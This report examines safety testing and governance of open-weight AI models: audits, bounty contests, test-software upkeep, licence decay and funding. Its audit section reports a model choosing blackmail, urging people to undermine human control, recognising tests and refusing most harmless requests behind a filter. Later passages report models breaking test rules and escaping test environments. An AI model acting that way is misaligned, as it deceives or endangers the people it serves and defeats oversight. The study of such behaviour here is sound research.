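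K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to about half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Agarwal rented access instead and tested two copies. Moonshot hosted one, with reasoning on and a filter in front of the model. The cloud company Together hosted the other from the official weights, with reasoning off and no filter.

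| Test | Moonshot's copy | Together's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional company scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

The refusal figures are the audit's most useful result. Moonshot's copy seemed overly cautious because its filter returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts. Someone who tested only that copy would have learned very little about the model that people can download.

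Agarwal's explanation of the other differences is less convincing. The two copies differ in host, filter and reasoning, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. K3 may blackmail less because it reasons first or because Moonshot's filter catches some of the attempts. Agarwal could have separated these effects by also testing the official weights with reasoning on and no filter. He does say that the first copy gives only a lower bound on bad behaviour, and that neither copy shows the worst the model could do.

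He used 100 trials for each blackmail figure, enough to show that the two copies really differed. He also ran the same tests on three other models in the same period, and they varied far more than K3 did. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But each trial was a single exchange without tools, which is a poor imitation of an AI agent that works inside a company for days.

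The audit is fairly open. Agarwal describes all the logs as public, but the logs of K3's individual answers to the biology and cybersecurity questions are missing. Without them, others cannot check K3's score of 88.9% on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in *Deep Ignorance*. The refusal figures in an appendix also do not match those in the main text, which a second reader might have caught before publication.

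Working alone also made the testing harder. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access after he sent it biology questions from the test, because its systems treated them as prohibited use. He had relied on OpenAI models for comparison and to score K3's answers. The public institutes are in a much better position because American companies switch off some safeguards to let them measure what closed models can do.

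The audit is good evidence that results from a hosted copy can be very misleading, and a reason to investigate K3's honesty and persuasion further. It is weak evidence of how often K3 would blackmail anyone in real use, partly because the model usually detected that it was being tested.

### Models that recognise tests or break their rules

Agarwal read 100 transcripts from Moonshot's copy and judged that K3 had recognised the test in every one. In 42 of them it used the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the published study the scenarios came from, and in 53 it named Anthropic, which ran that study. One AI judge agreed with him on 93 of the transcripts and a second agreed on 73. Because he found no transcripts without recognition, this check can't show how often the judges would report recognition when there was none.

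K3 may have learned about the scenarios from its training data, which would be a problem for anyone who reuses well-known tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may go along with a story it has identified as fictional. In Together's copy, K3 recognised the blackmail scenario 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of the trials. It recognised a scenario involving murder 98% of the time and never took the harmful option, so recognition alone does not predict what the model will do. Testers could write new scenarios and keep them private, but that would make their work harder for others to check.

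Tests of ability can overstate a model's skill if the model breaks the rules. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 broke a test's instructions to reach correct answers when the security company Irregular tested it. But the same behaviour would help a real attacker, who does not care whether a model follows the rules. Someone has to read the records of individual runs to tell whether a score reflects the skill being tested or broken instructions.

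Testing can also be dangerous. MacCarthy reports that K3 got out of its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because Irregular had set up the test incorrectly, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Volunteers who test the next strong hacking model at home could make the same mistake and would probably be slower to notice it.

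### The public institutes

AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. According to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary re-established it under its present name in June 2025. Some newer NIST documents use the name CAISSI.

Both institutes can do things that few outside groups can. They keep private tests that developers can't train towards, pay for long runs on simulated networks, and compare open models with closed ones whose safeguards are partly disabled. They also repeat the same tests on each new model, so readers can follow progress.

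But they test only a few models, mostly those likely to lead. The open models that NIST lists as subjects of separate assessments all come from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. This is partly because of who makes the strongest models, but the tests for Chinese censorship suggest that it also reflects what the US government wants to know. An American company may adapt one of these models and release the new version without either institute examining it.

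Outside testers focus mostly on hacking. GLM-5.3 had at least four within 11 weeks: CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute. All four tested its hacking ability. The Japanese institute published its results on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Having several teams confirm that a model is dangerous is useful, but the fourth hacking test probably adds less than a first thorough test for biological risks would have. Hacking is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Governments may test for biological risks without publishing the results, so public reports could understate what governments know.

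### The US review and its exemption for open models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models. It lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August, the White House showed the leading AI companies how the review would work. According to three people familiar with the review, it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

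According to 新华网, the review covers closed American models whose test scores show the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might be included later if they made a large enough jump in ability. The government had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check its exact terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework made public, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

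One reason for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so reviewers with limited time should look at closed models first. The administration also wants to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose its lead over China. Small developers would find a 30-day wait harder to bear than OpenAI would. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, which feared that officials were about to restrict Chinese open models.

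MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but wrong to win an exemption from safety review. He points to Meta, which plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The previous version, which was closed, broke into another company's systems during a test, and he sees no sense in reviewing the new one less carefully just because anyone will be able to download it.

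Opponents reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy responds that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their outputs. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the maker of a closed model can still block users and repair the service. A stronger answer is that a review can measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone.

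Enforcement is a harder problem. A review has little effect unless the government can keep models that fail it off the market, and critics say that published weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach both. The size of the newest models supports his argument, since few criminals own enough hardware to run K3. The argument is weaker for foreign governments and for smaller models that are nearly as good.

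The review framework covers only US developers, so it would not have applied to Kimi or GLM even if it had included American open models. MacCarthy would require a safety review before any model, including a foreign one, could be sold in the United States, and wants Washington to seek China's cooperation. For now, CAISI can test Chinese models after release, as it did with GLM-5.3 in September, six weeks after the White House told companies about the exemption.

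## Who does the routine evaluation and governance work?

A few people at non-profits, companies and government institutes seem to do most of the routine evaluation and governance work on open models, and volunteers do many smaller pieces of it, though nobody has measured the shares precisely. The work includes making test software work with new models, reading flaw reports from outsiders, dealing with harmful uploads and writing the rules for using a model.

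### Test software and its maintainers

To run a test such as WMDP, a researcher needs software that turns each question into a prompt, sends it to the model, finds the answer in the reply and marks it. If two teams write their own software, small differences in wording or marking can give the same model different scores.

EleutherAI has maintained the Language Model Evaluation Harness, usually called lm-eval, as shared software for routine model evaluation since 2020. EleutherAI says hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, have used it. Hugging Face also used it to score models for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models.

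One person does much of the maintenance of lm-eval. *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, from the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, lists 48 changes by 29 people in version 0.4.9.1, from 2025. A maintainer with the username baberabb wrote 16 of the changes, and nobody else wrote more than four. Twenty of the 29 had never contributed before.

The occasional contributors wrote all the new tests in that release, including some for Egyptian Arabic and Basque. The main maintainer's 16 changes fixed settings, deleted old files and repaired things that had stopped working. This suggests that many people will add a test they need, but few will maintain tests that others wrote. However, one release is a small sample, and counting changes gives a one-word correction the same weight as a week's work.

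Much of the repair work followed from changes in models or other software. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the maintainers added a setting that removes the reasoning before the answer is scored. They allowed longer answers in a set of mathematics tests and corrected the addresses of several datasets. They also blocked a new version of a data-loading library because some tests did not yet work with it. Three people worked on making a coding test reproduce one Llama model's official score.

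Some of these faults are easier to miss than a crashed test. If the software cuts off a long answer before the model reaches its conclusion, it may mark the answer wrong. In a test of dangerous knowledge, that error would make a model look safer than it is.

The project's maintainers also had a backlog of 628 open issues and proposed changes at the start of September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. An automated check that August found a recorded approval for only 22 of 30 recent changes, so about a quarter may have been added without a second person checking them.

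EleutherAI (2023) listed contributors to the December 2023 release from its own staff and community, Hugging Face, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, Peking University and several smaller companies and universities. The list does not show who paid for the work, because a Hugging Face engineer, for example, might contribute as part of the job or in their own time.

### Inspect and its community tests

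UK AISI developed Inspect, which does a similar job to lm-eval. According to its documentation, Inspect also supports tests in which a model uses tools, holds a longer conversation or has its answers marked by another model. Those features matter for hacking tests, where the model has to take many steps. The security company Socket lists two maintainers for the Inspect package, though this may count only the people with permission to publish it.

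Inspect Evals is a separate collection of tests that run on this software. AISI created it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. It began with dozens of tests in subjects including cybersecurity, safeguards and mathematics, according to Allaire in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. Outsiders contributed many of the tests. AISI paid Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection, and the developers were remote contractors, according to a forum comment by Jay, who reviewed contributions as its head of technology and standards.

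Arcadia Impact's page on the funding site Manifund lists three aims for the maintainers: to cover the tests safety researchers need, to keep their quality high and to respond quickly to contributors and users. Expanding coverage leaves the maintainers less time for the other two aims, because they have to check and repair every new test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, a 2025 paper about the collection, treats maintenance itself as a research subject, after only eight months of experience.

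Inspect Evals has since moved to Generality Labs, a London non-profit, and become less open to volunteers. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the maintainers now accept code only from people they have approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload the record of a test run for the maintainers to examine. The maintainers no longer have to review strangers' code, but they have to do more of the repairs themselves.

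Nobody maintains the copy of lm-eval made by BigScience, the volunteer project behind the BLOOM language model. According to Ecosyste.ms, it was last changed in May 2023 and has 15 open issues. Anyone can still download it, but it predates today's reasoning models and lacks the later repairs. A researcher who used it now would have to redo much of that work or risk getting wrong scores.

### Reporting flaws in OLMo

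Many software companies pay outsiders a reward, or bounty, for useful reports of security bugs. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this that AI researchers tried in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in Ai2's OLMo and in WildGuard, another model that screened OLMo's prompts and answers. They filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, an average of $37 per report.

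The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Every language model sometimes fails, so participants had to find a pattern that contradicted the model card, not just one bad answer. The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups.

A participant needed a lot of evidence to challenge that figure. If the true refusal rate was 90%, the model would give about two bad answers in 20 questions instead of the one the card implied, which could easily be chance. In 300 questions, it would give about 30 instead of 15, which would be hard to dismiss.

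The winner of the prize for best single report described the work in an article for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The winner asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and OLMo invented their contents. The judges thought the first report, which used eight prompts, was promising but asked for 20, so the winner added more and resubmitted it. In response, the organisers changed the model card to warn people not to rely on OLMo for legal advice.

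### The work of judging reports

Researchers from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, judged the reports with help from two companies and from volunteers. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. Even at half an hour per report, judging all 200 would have taken 100 hours.

The judges saved time by starting with quick checks and studying only the reports that passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had found a single example of a known problem. But the judges spent much of the event explaining to participants what they wanted.

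On the first day, they introduced a $50 payment for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a wider flaw. This kept people involved but encouraged them to produce jailbreaks in bulk, so that evening the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to document wider failures and eventually earned $2,350.

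Some reports required specialist knowledge to judge. The judges consulted legal experts and had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. On the second day, they required submissions in English because they had trouble assessing answers in Japanese and Korean, which excluded flaws that appear only in other languages.

Spot checks also found reports whose claims did not match their data. The judges could check because the software had recorded every prompt and answer. While reading reports, they also found a mistake in the organisers' setup. The organisers had configured WildGuard to prompt OLMo to try again and refuse, although they had expected a stricter setting. OLMo did not always follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier.

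The main immediate result was a better model card. Ai2 could also use the reports to improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard. The exercise is good evidence that outsiders can quickly find flaws worth knowing about. It is also evidence that they need a lot of help from people who know the model. Few of the small teams that upload models could provide that help.

### Legal protection and shared reporting

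Most AI developers have no equivalent of the DEF CON judges. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to set up broad programmes for reporting flaws and to protect researchers from legal action. Its 34 authors include researchers at Hugging Face and McGregor of the OLMo exercise. In a talk of the same name, Longpre said that Google alone had paid $12 million in a year to people who found problems in its software. Most people who report flaws in how an AI model behaves can expect no payment, though OpenAI and Anthropic have started bounty programmes.

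Companies' terms of service create part of the legal risk. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that a ban on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection could, if read broadly, cover ordinary safety tests. Under the proposed "safe harbour", a company would publish rules for researchers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that someone had broken those rules.

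Someone who tests a downloaded model under a permissive licence has less need of this promise not to sue, because they don't need an account with the model's developer. They may still need an account with another developer to compare the model with closed ones, or to use a closed model to mark its answers. Agarwal was doing both for the Kimi K3 audit when OpenAI closed the account. A promise not to sue would not have helped, because OpenAI did not go to court. Researchers would also need a guarantee of continued access.

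For open models, the harder problem is telling everyone affected by a flaw. A jailbreak that works on one of Alibaba's Qwen models may also work on many of that model's derivatives, and the person who finds it can't contact everyone who made one. Jailbreaks also often work across different companies' models, so Longpre and colleagues propose shared infrastructure to pass reports to every organisation that a flaw may affect. Someone would have to run that service, check the reports and decide who should see them before the public does. Tse and colleagues point out that a repair reaches modified models only if their makers adopt it.

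### OpenAI's gpt-oss contest

OpenAI offered much more money when it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. It gave outsiders three weeks to find new kinds of bad behaviour in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version, and offered $50,000 to each of ten winning teams. Infosecurity Magazine reported that most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory could run the smaller version, which made it suitable for a public contest.

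| | OLMo at DEF CON, 2024 | gpt-oss contest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 days | 21 days |
| Participants | 495 | More than 5,900 |
| Submissions | 200 | More than 600 |
| Prizes | $7,400 paid | $500,000 |
| Payments | Usually $50 or $500 per accepted report | $50,000 for each of ten teams |
| Judges | Researchers from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes | Experts from OpenAI and other laboratories |

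The number of participants comes from *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich. This number probably overstates how many people did substantial work. According to Turkmenportal, a team could have at most five members and submit one entry, so the 600 entries came from no more than 3,000 people. Around half of those who signed up, and perhaps many more, submitted nothing.

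The winners included the company Holistic AI (2025) and University College London, which together compared attacks on a model alone with attacks on the same model working as an agent. The MCML team placed in the top 20 with a study of ways around safeguards in reasoning models. The contest ended with a workshop where prize-winners and runners-up presented their findings, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. One researcher each from OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke.

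OpenAI's contest attracted a lot of skilled labour, but its prizes suited occasional discoveries better than the regular work of repeating old tests, which every new model needs. About one entry in 60 won a prize. A careful team that confirmed known weaknesses, or found that an attack no longer worked, had little chance of being paid, because OpenAI asked for problems that nobody had reported before.

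OpenAI opened the contest on the day it released the weights, so the participants' findings could not change that release, but they could affect OpenAI's later models and help other developers. OpenAI said that each new problem could become a reusable test. Two days after the launch, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) praised the company for asking outsiders but criticised it for not explaining how it would act on their findings. Weedon wanted OpenAI to publish which risks it chose to address, its reasons, and whether the findings led to changes or only to more documentation. At DEF CON, by contrast, anyone could compare the model card before and after.

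### Moderating uploads

Hugging Face has to moderate models that it did not make and whose makers it may not know. Its site had about 2.1 million public models in October 2025 and more than three million by the end of November 2026, an increase of roughly 2,000 a day. If a moderator spent ten minutes on each new model, the company would need more than 40 people working eight hours a day, weekends included. Moderators therefore have to rely on automatic checks and complaints, and can closely examine only a small share of uploads.

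Handling a single complaint can take a lot of work. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) examines Hugging Face's removal of models connected with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, including one that imitated Xi singing. Staff found that the model used another project whose licence barred political uses, and removed it for that reason. They had to find out what the model was built from, read an unusual licence and judge how the uploader meant to use the model.

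Hugging Face at first hid details of the removal request. After journalists reported on a draft of the study, the company revealed some of those details and said the rightsholder had made the request. The case was more about politics than safety, but moderators face similar questions when they want to remove a dangerous model. Without a public record of the decision, outsiders can't tell whether the company applies its rules consistently.

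Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some users want to use these models to cause harm, while others want a model that does not refuse innocent requests. Researchers can also use them to study what a model can do when it does not refuse. Removing all of them from a platform would make misuse less convenient, but it would also make some safety research harder, and determined users could still share the files elsewhere.

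### How use restrictions disappear

Some developers publish their models with rules against uses such as surveillance or making malware. When someone modifies one of these models and uploads the result, the new model keeps most of the original's abilities, but the uploader has to copy the rules onto its page or into its licence file because the weights don't contain them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with published use restrictions, going up to ten steps from the original. A fine-tuned copy of a Llama model is one step from the original, and a compressed version of that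 copy is two.

The share of descendants that still displayed restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about an eighth of the starting share would remain after four steps. The researchers used software to recognise restrictions, and it agreed with the final human judgement 95% of the time in a check of 200 licences, so classification errors are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

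They also asked whether an outsider could work out from public pages which rules applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original, 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. Between two and four steps, the share sometimes rose above half, perhaps because different kinds of models are common at each distance. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first distance at which fewer than a fifth of models can be checked. The first step may matter more than the seventh, because far more models are close to an original than far from it.

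Merging several models can also weaken use restrictions. Makers of merged models chose a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when only some of the parent models had use restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all of them did. The difference is small, and the age of the models could explain part of it.

Xu and colleagues simulated ways Hugging Face might handle missing information. One rule, copying the strictest terms from a model's ancestors, made no difference to the seven-step limit when the platform applied it to fewer than half of the models with missing information. Many families begin with a model that has no stated licence, so there is nothing to copy.

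A second rule would require every uploader to state a licence, and would treat a model as restricted if the licences of its ancestors were unclear. Applying this rule to half of the models with missing information moved the limit to an average of 8.5 steps. Applying it to three-quarters moved the average to about 20, though results ranged from eight to more than 30. Even this better rule would therefore need enforcement across hundreds of thousands of pages. A lasting solution might store the licence history in the weights or in a register kept by the platform.

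### Does it matter if the restrictions disappear?

Xu and colleagues make clear that the legal duties still apply when somebody forgets to copy them. The omission mainly affects people who would obey the rules if they could find them, and anyone who later tries to establish who was responsible for harm.

Many popular models have no use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of 500 leading models on Hugging Face and found that 61.4% used permissive open-source licences. About 21% had use restrictions, including Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

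Software developers lose track of the rules too. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software projects kept the obligations of the specialised AI licences on the models they used. These obligations can include passing on the licence text, so the other 99.6% did not necessarily use a model for something forbidden, but their users would probably never see the restrictions.

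For safety, the loss of other documentation may be more serious. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that model cards get shorter as people repeatedly modify a model, while phrases such as "automatically generated" become much more common. The warning about legal advice that participants secured at DEF CON could disappear in the same way, leaving users of a modified OLMo unaware of a flaw it still has.

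### BigScience

BigScience was an ambitious attempt to have volunteers write the rules for a large model while they built it. More than a thousand researchers took part between 2021 and 2022, many alongside jobs at universities and companies. Hugging Face coordinated the project, and a French public supercomputer supplied the computing power. The volunteers produced BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that could write in 46 human languages.

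Some volunteers chose sources of text in languages they knew, while others worked on privacy and on how the organisations that supplied data could keep control of it. Another group wrote an ethical charter. Lawyers and researchers then turned some of its principles into a licence that allowed most uses of BLOOM but prohibited others, such as giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to include the same restrictions.

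The licence, one of the first Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) for a large language model, outlasted the project. In September 2022, 0.54% of models on Hugging Face used an open licence of this type, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that RAILs were the second most common type of licence there by early 2024, partly because the image generator Stable Diffusion used one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists StarCoder, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Falcon among later models with similar restrictions.

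As these licences spread, companies added, removed and rewrote clauses, so someone who knows BLOOM's rules can't assume that Llama has the same ones. The licences seldom provide for anyone to check whether users comply. *Stronger Together* (2023), which discusses how charters, licences and documentation can support one another, includes a licence under which users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model. This could help safety fixes spread, but developers have no practical way to know who has ignored the clause.

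BigScience's licence lasted because other people could copy it without the project's help. BigScience's copy of lm-eval needed regular repairs, which stopped within a year of BLOOM's release. Volunteers can produce a charter, a dataset or a licence in a year of concentrated work, but they find it much harder to keep software working or answer complaints for years after the project has ended.

### Why too few people do this work

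Researchers can publish a paper about a test they invent, but may get only a line in the release notes for repairing someone else's. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about documentation, citing earlier research that found organisations value it less than work on models. Maintaining a test can be a bad use of time for an academic who needs publications to get the next job, even when hundreds of other researchers depend on that test.

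The pay is also unreliable. A DEF CON participant could spend two days on a report and earn nothing, and most teams in OpenAI's contest earned nothing. People who judge reports or maintain software can receive a salary, but their work has few visible results when it goes well, because nobody notices the wrong scores that maintainers prevent.

Often, nobody is clearly responsible for this work. If a fine-tuned copy of a Qwen model gives dangerous advice, Alibaba can say that somebody else changed the model. The person who changed it may no longer maintain it, and Hugging Face only hosts the file. Each could reasonably expect another to investigate.

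However, paid staff and contractors do much of the upkeep. AISI paid contractors to maintain Inspect Evals, Ai2 and UL researchers judged the OLMo reports, and Hugging Face employees decide which models to remove. At least some lm-eval contributors work for companies or institutions that use it, and employers have a good reason to pay for fixes to tests they rely on.

The available records don't show how much of this work is paid, because usernames and job titles don't reveal whether someone worked in paid time, and the number of changes is a poor measure of the hours they took. For a proper estimate, maintainers would have to record their hours, including time spent reviewing, answering questions and judging reports, and say who paid for them. The records do support the weaker conclusion that paid staff do much of the most demanding work and that a project can depend heavily on very few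 of them.

Paid work also follows the employer's needs. AISI has reason to pay for the tests it uses, and Ai2 for checks on its own model. Neither has much reason to maintain the documentation of a model that someone else has modified, and that person may have no budget. Models made by individuals and small teams are therefore the least likely to have anyone answering flaw reports, although people download them in large numbers.

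## Who pays for safety work on open models, and is it enough?

Foundations, governments and a few AI companies pay for most of the known independent safety work on open models. The models bring in little revenue compared with how much people use them, and a company that runs one doesn't have to help pay for testing it.

### Why heavy use brings in little money

Mozilla reports that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue, though the two figures probably come from different periods. The usage figure is a share of tokens that passed through OpenRouter, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026). The 4% matches the work of the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whom Mozilla also cites, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*.

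*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined OpenRouter's usage records with its prices from May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. It found that open models accounted for 20% of the tokens and about 4% of the revenue, while closed models made up the rest. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) also gives 20%, not a third, when it cites Mozilla's report.

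Open models bring in little revenue because their prices are low. Closed models cost about six times as much per token. If customers buy 20 units from open models at $1 each and 80 units from closed models at $6 each, they spend $20 of their $500 on open models, or 4%. At the same prices, a third of the tokens would bring in nearly 8% of revenue. "A fifth of use and 4% of revenue" is therefore the better summary for mid-2025.

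OpenRouter handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on running AI models through APIs. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people unusually willing to use open models, so these models' share elsewhere may be lower. The data also leaves out chatbot subscriptions, which mostly benefit companies with closed models, and the use of models on people's own machines, which earns the developer nothing.

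The figures are also getting old, and open models may now earn more than 4%. By August 2026 most of the top models on OpenRouter were open-weight. That month DeepSeek began charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price.

Much of this revenue never reaches the developers. Once the weights are public, a hosting company such as Together AI can sell access to a model without having paid to train it. Many hosts offer the same models, so competition pushes their prices down towards the cost of computing. Developers that sell access to their own open models must compete with those prices. The people who maintain test software or write safety questions have even less to sell, because they give their work away.

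Users of open models gain the most financially. Carey reports that the payments company Stripe cut its cost of running models by 73% after it switched to open ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that users of open models would spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if they had to use closed ones. They also estimate that customers could save another $24.8 billion by switching whenever an open model is cheaper and better on standard tests. This larger figure is speculative because they extrapolate from a small part of the market and leave out other reasons for preferring a closed model.

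### Foundations and company funds

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, has run one of the largest grant programmes for technical AI safety. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the foundation's request for proposals, planned about $40 million in spending over five months in 2025, with more available if enough good proposals arrived. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants started with a 300-word summary, and the foundation aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

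None of the call's 21 research areas was specifically about open models, but several suited them, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights or using its activations to detect bad behaviour. The call also offered research organisations general support, which can fund upkeep because it isn't tied to a new discovery. Grants for single projects would usually last six months to two years, which is long enough for a good study but too short to guarantee that later models are tested.

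Some of Open Philanthropy's money passes through other organisations. FAR.AI, the non-profit that helped to build *TamperBench*, has $12 million from the foundation to give to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers nominated by experts, because it doesn't have enough staff to assess more applications. A volunteer with a useful test but no contacts in the field would struggle to get a grant. The page lists four projects, including one by Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland that aims to protect models against jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning.

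Under its new name, the foundation also granted Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. The grant is for general support, and Epoch AI studies AI progress broadly, including how far open models trail closed ones, so counting the full amount as money for open-model safety would be misleading.

AI companies pay into the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropic donors in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million. The fund chose its second group of 11 grantees from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each on average. The group includes FAR.AI, SecureBio and Apollo Research. The grantees' subjects, such as biosecurity, hacking and the monitoring of AI agents, apply to both open and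 closed models.

The Meridian Institute, which had run the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over the fund that year and said it would spend the remaining money on narrow projects on urgent problems. Routine tests of every major open model would not fit that description well.

### Public money, credits and small appeals

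Governments pay for safety research through their own institutes and through grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to three UK AISI schemes: grants for "systemic" AI safety, rewards for new evaluations, and a programme for academics. AISI has also paid to maintain Inspect Evals.

Larger public sums go towards building AI. Carey reports that Canada has committed $890 million to a national supercomputer and the EU has mobilised €200 billion for AI infrastructure. Some safety researchers may get time on these machines, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did on Isambard, but that does not fund their salaries. In the United States, overall federal spending on science is due to fall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

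Thinking Machines has one of the few programmes specifically for safety research on open-weight models. After releasing Inkling, it offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. It wants applicants to study, among other things, whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive ones, and whether filters can find hazardous text without discarding too much ordinary science. It also suggests using small, cheap experiments to predict how safeguards will fail in larger ones.

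The credits suit these questions, which require a lot of fine-tuning, but researchers can't use them to pay a maintainer or buy time on another company's machines. They probably cost Thinking Machines less than their face value, since the company sets the price of its own service.

Netan Mangal, an engineer at a British AI security company, asked the public on Manifund for $13,400 to run the Open Source Model Safety Index. Mangal promised to publish a "safety card" for each of more than 20 models within three or four months. The cards would cover jailbreaks, harmful abilities and several other subjects. The project had tested one model by then. Mangal planned to do the work alongside a full-time job and asked for no salary.

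The requested total of $13,400 covers $8,000 for processors, $2,000 for AI models to mark answers, $1,500 for storage and hosting, $500 for software and $1,400 for unexpected costs. The budget also lists $900 for coffee and Red Bull, which would bring the total to $14,300. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had already given $2,000 in July 2026.

Mangal argues that thousands of organisations privately run nearly the same tests on the same models, so they waste money and nobody can compare the results. This is a good reason to publish tests, but $13,400 would pay for very little testing. At $4 per processor-hour, $8,000 buys 2,000 processor-hours. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least 18 processors and would use them up in under five days. The project could test many smaller models, or rent access to large ones, but it could not closely examine 20 of the largest.

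The appeal also overstates the gap by claiming that nobody systematically tracks how fine-tuning weakens safeguards across open models. *TamperBench* has already compared 21 models in this way. Mangal argues more convincingly that someone needs to keep doing it as new models appear.

| Source | Known amount | Only for open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | No |
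| FAR.AI's regranting | $12 million | No |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million since late 2023 | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss contest | $500,000 in prizes, once | Yes |
| Thinking Machines' grants | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | Yes |
| Open Source Model Safety Index | $13,400 requested, $2,000 received earlier | Yes |

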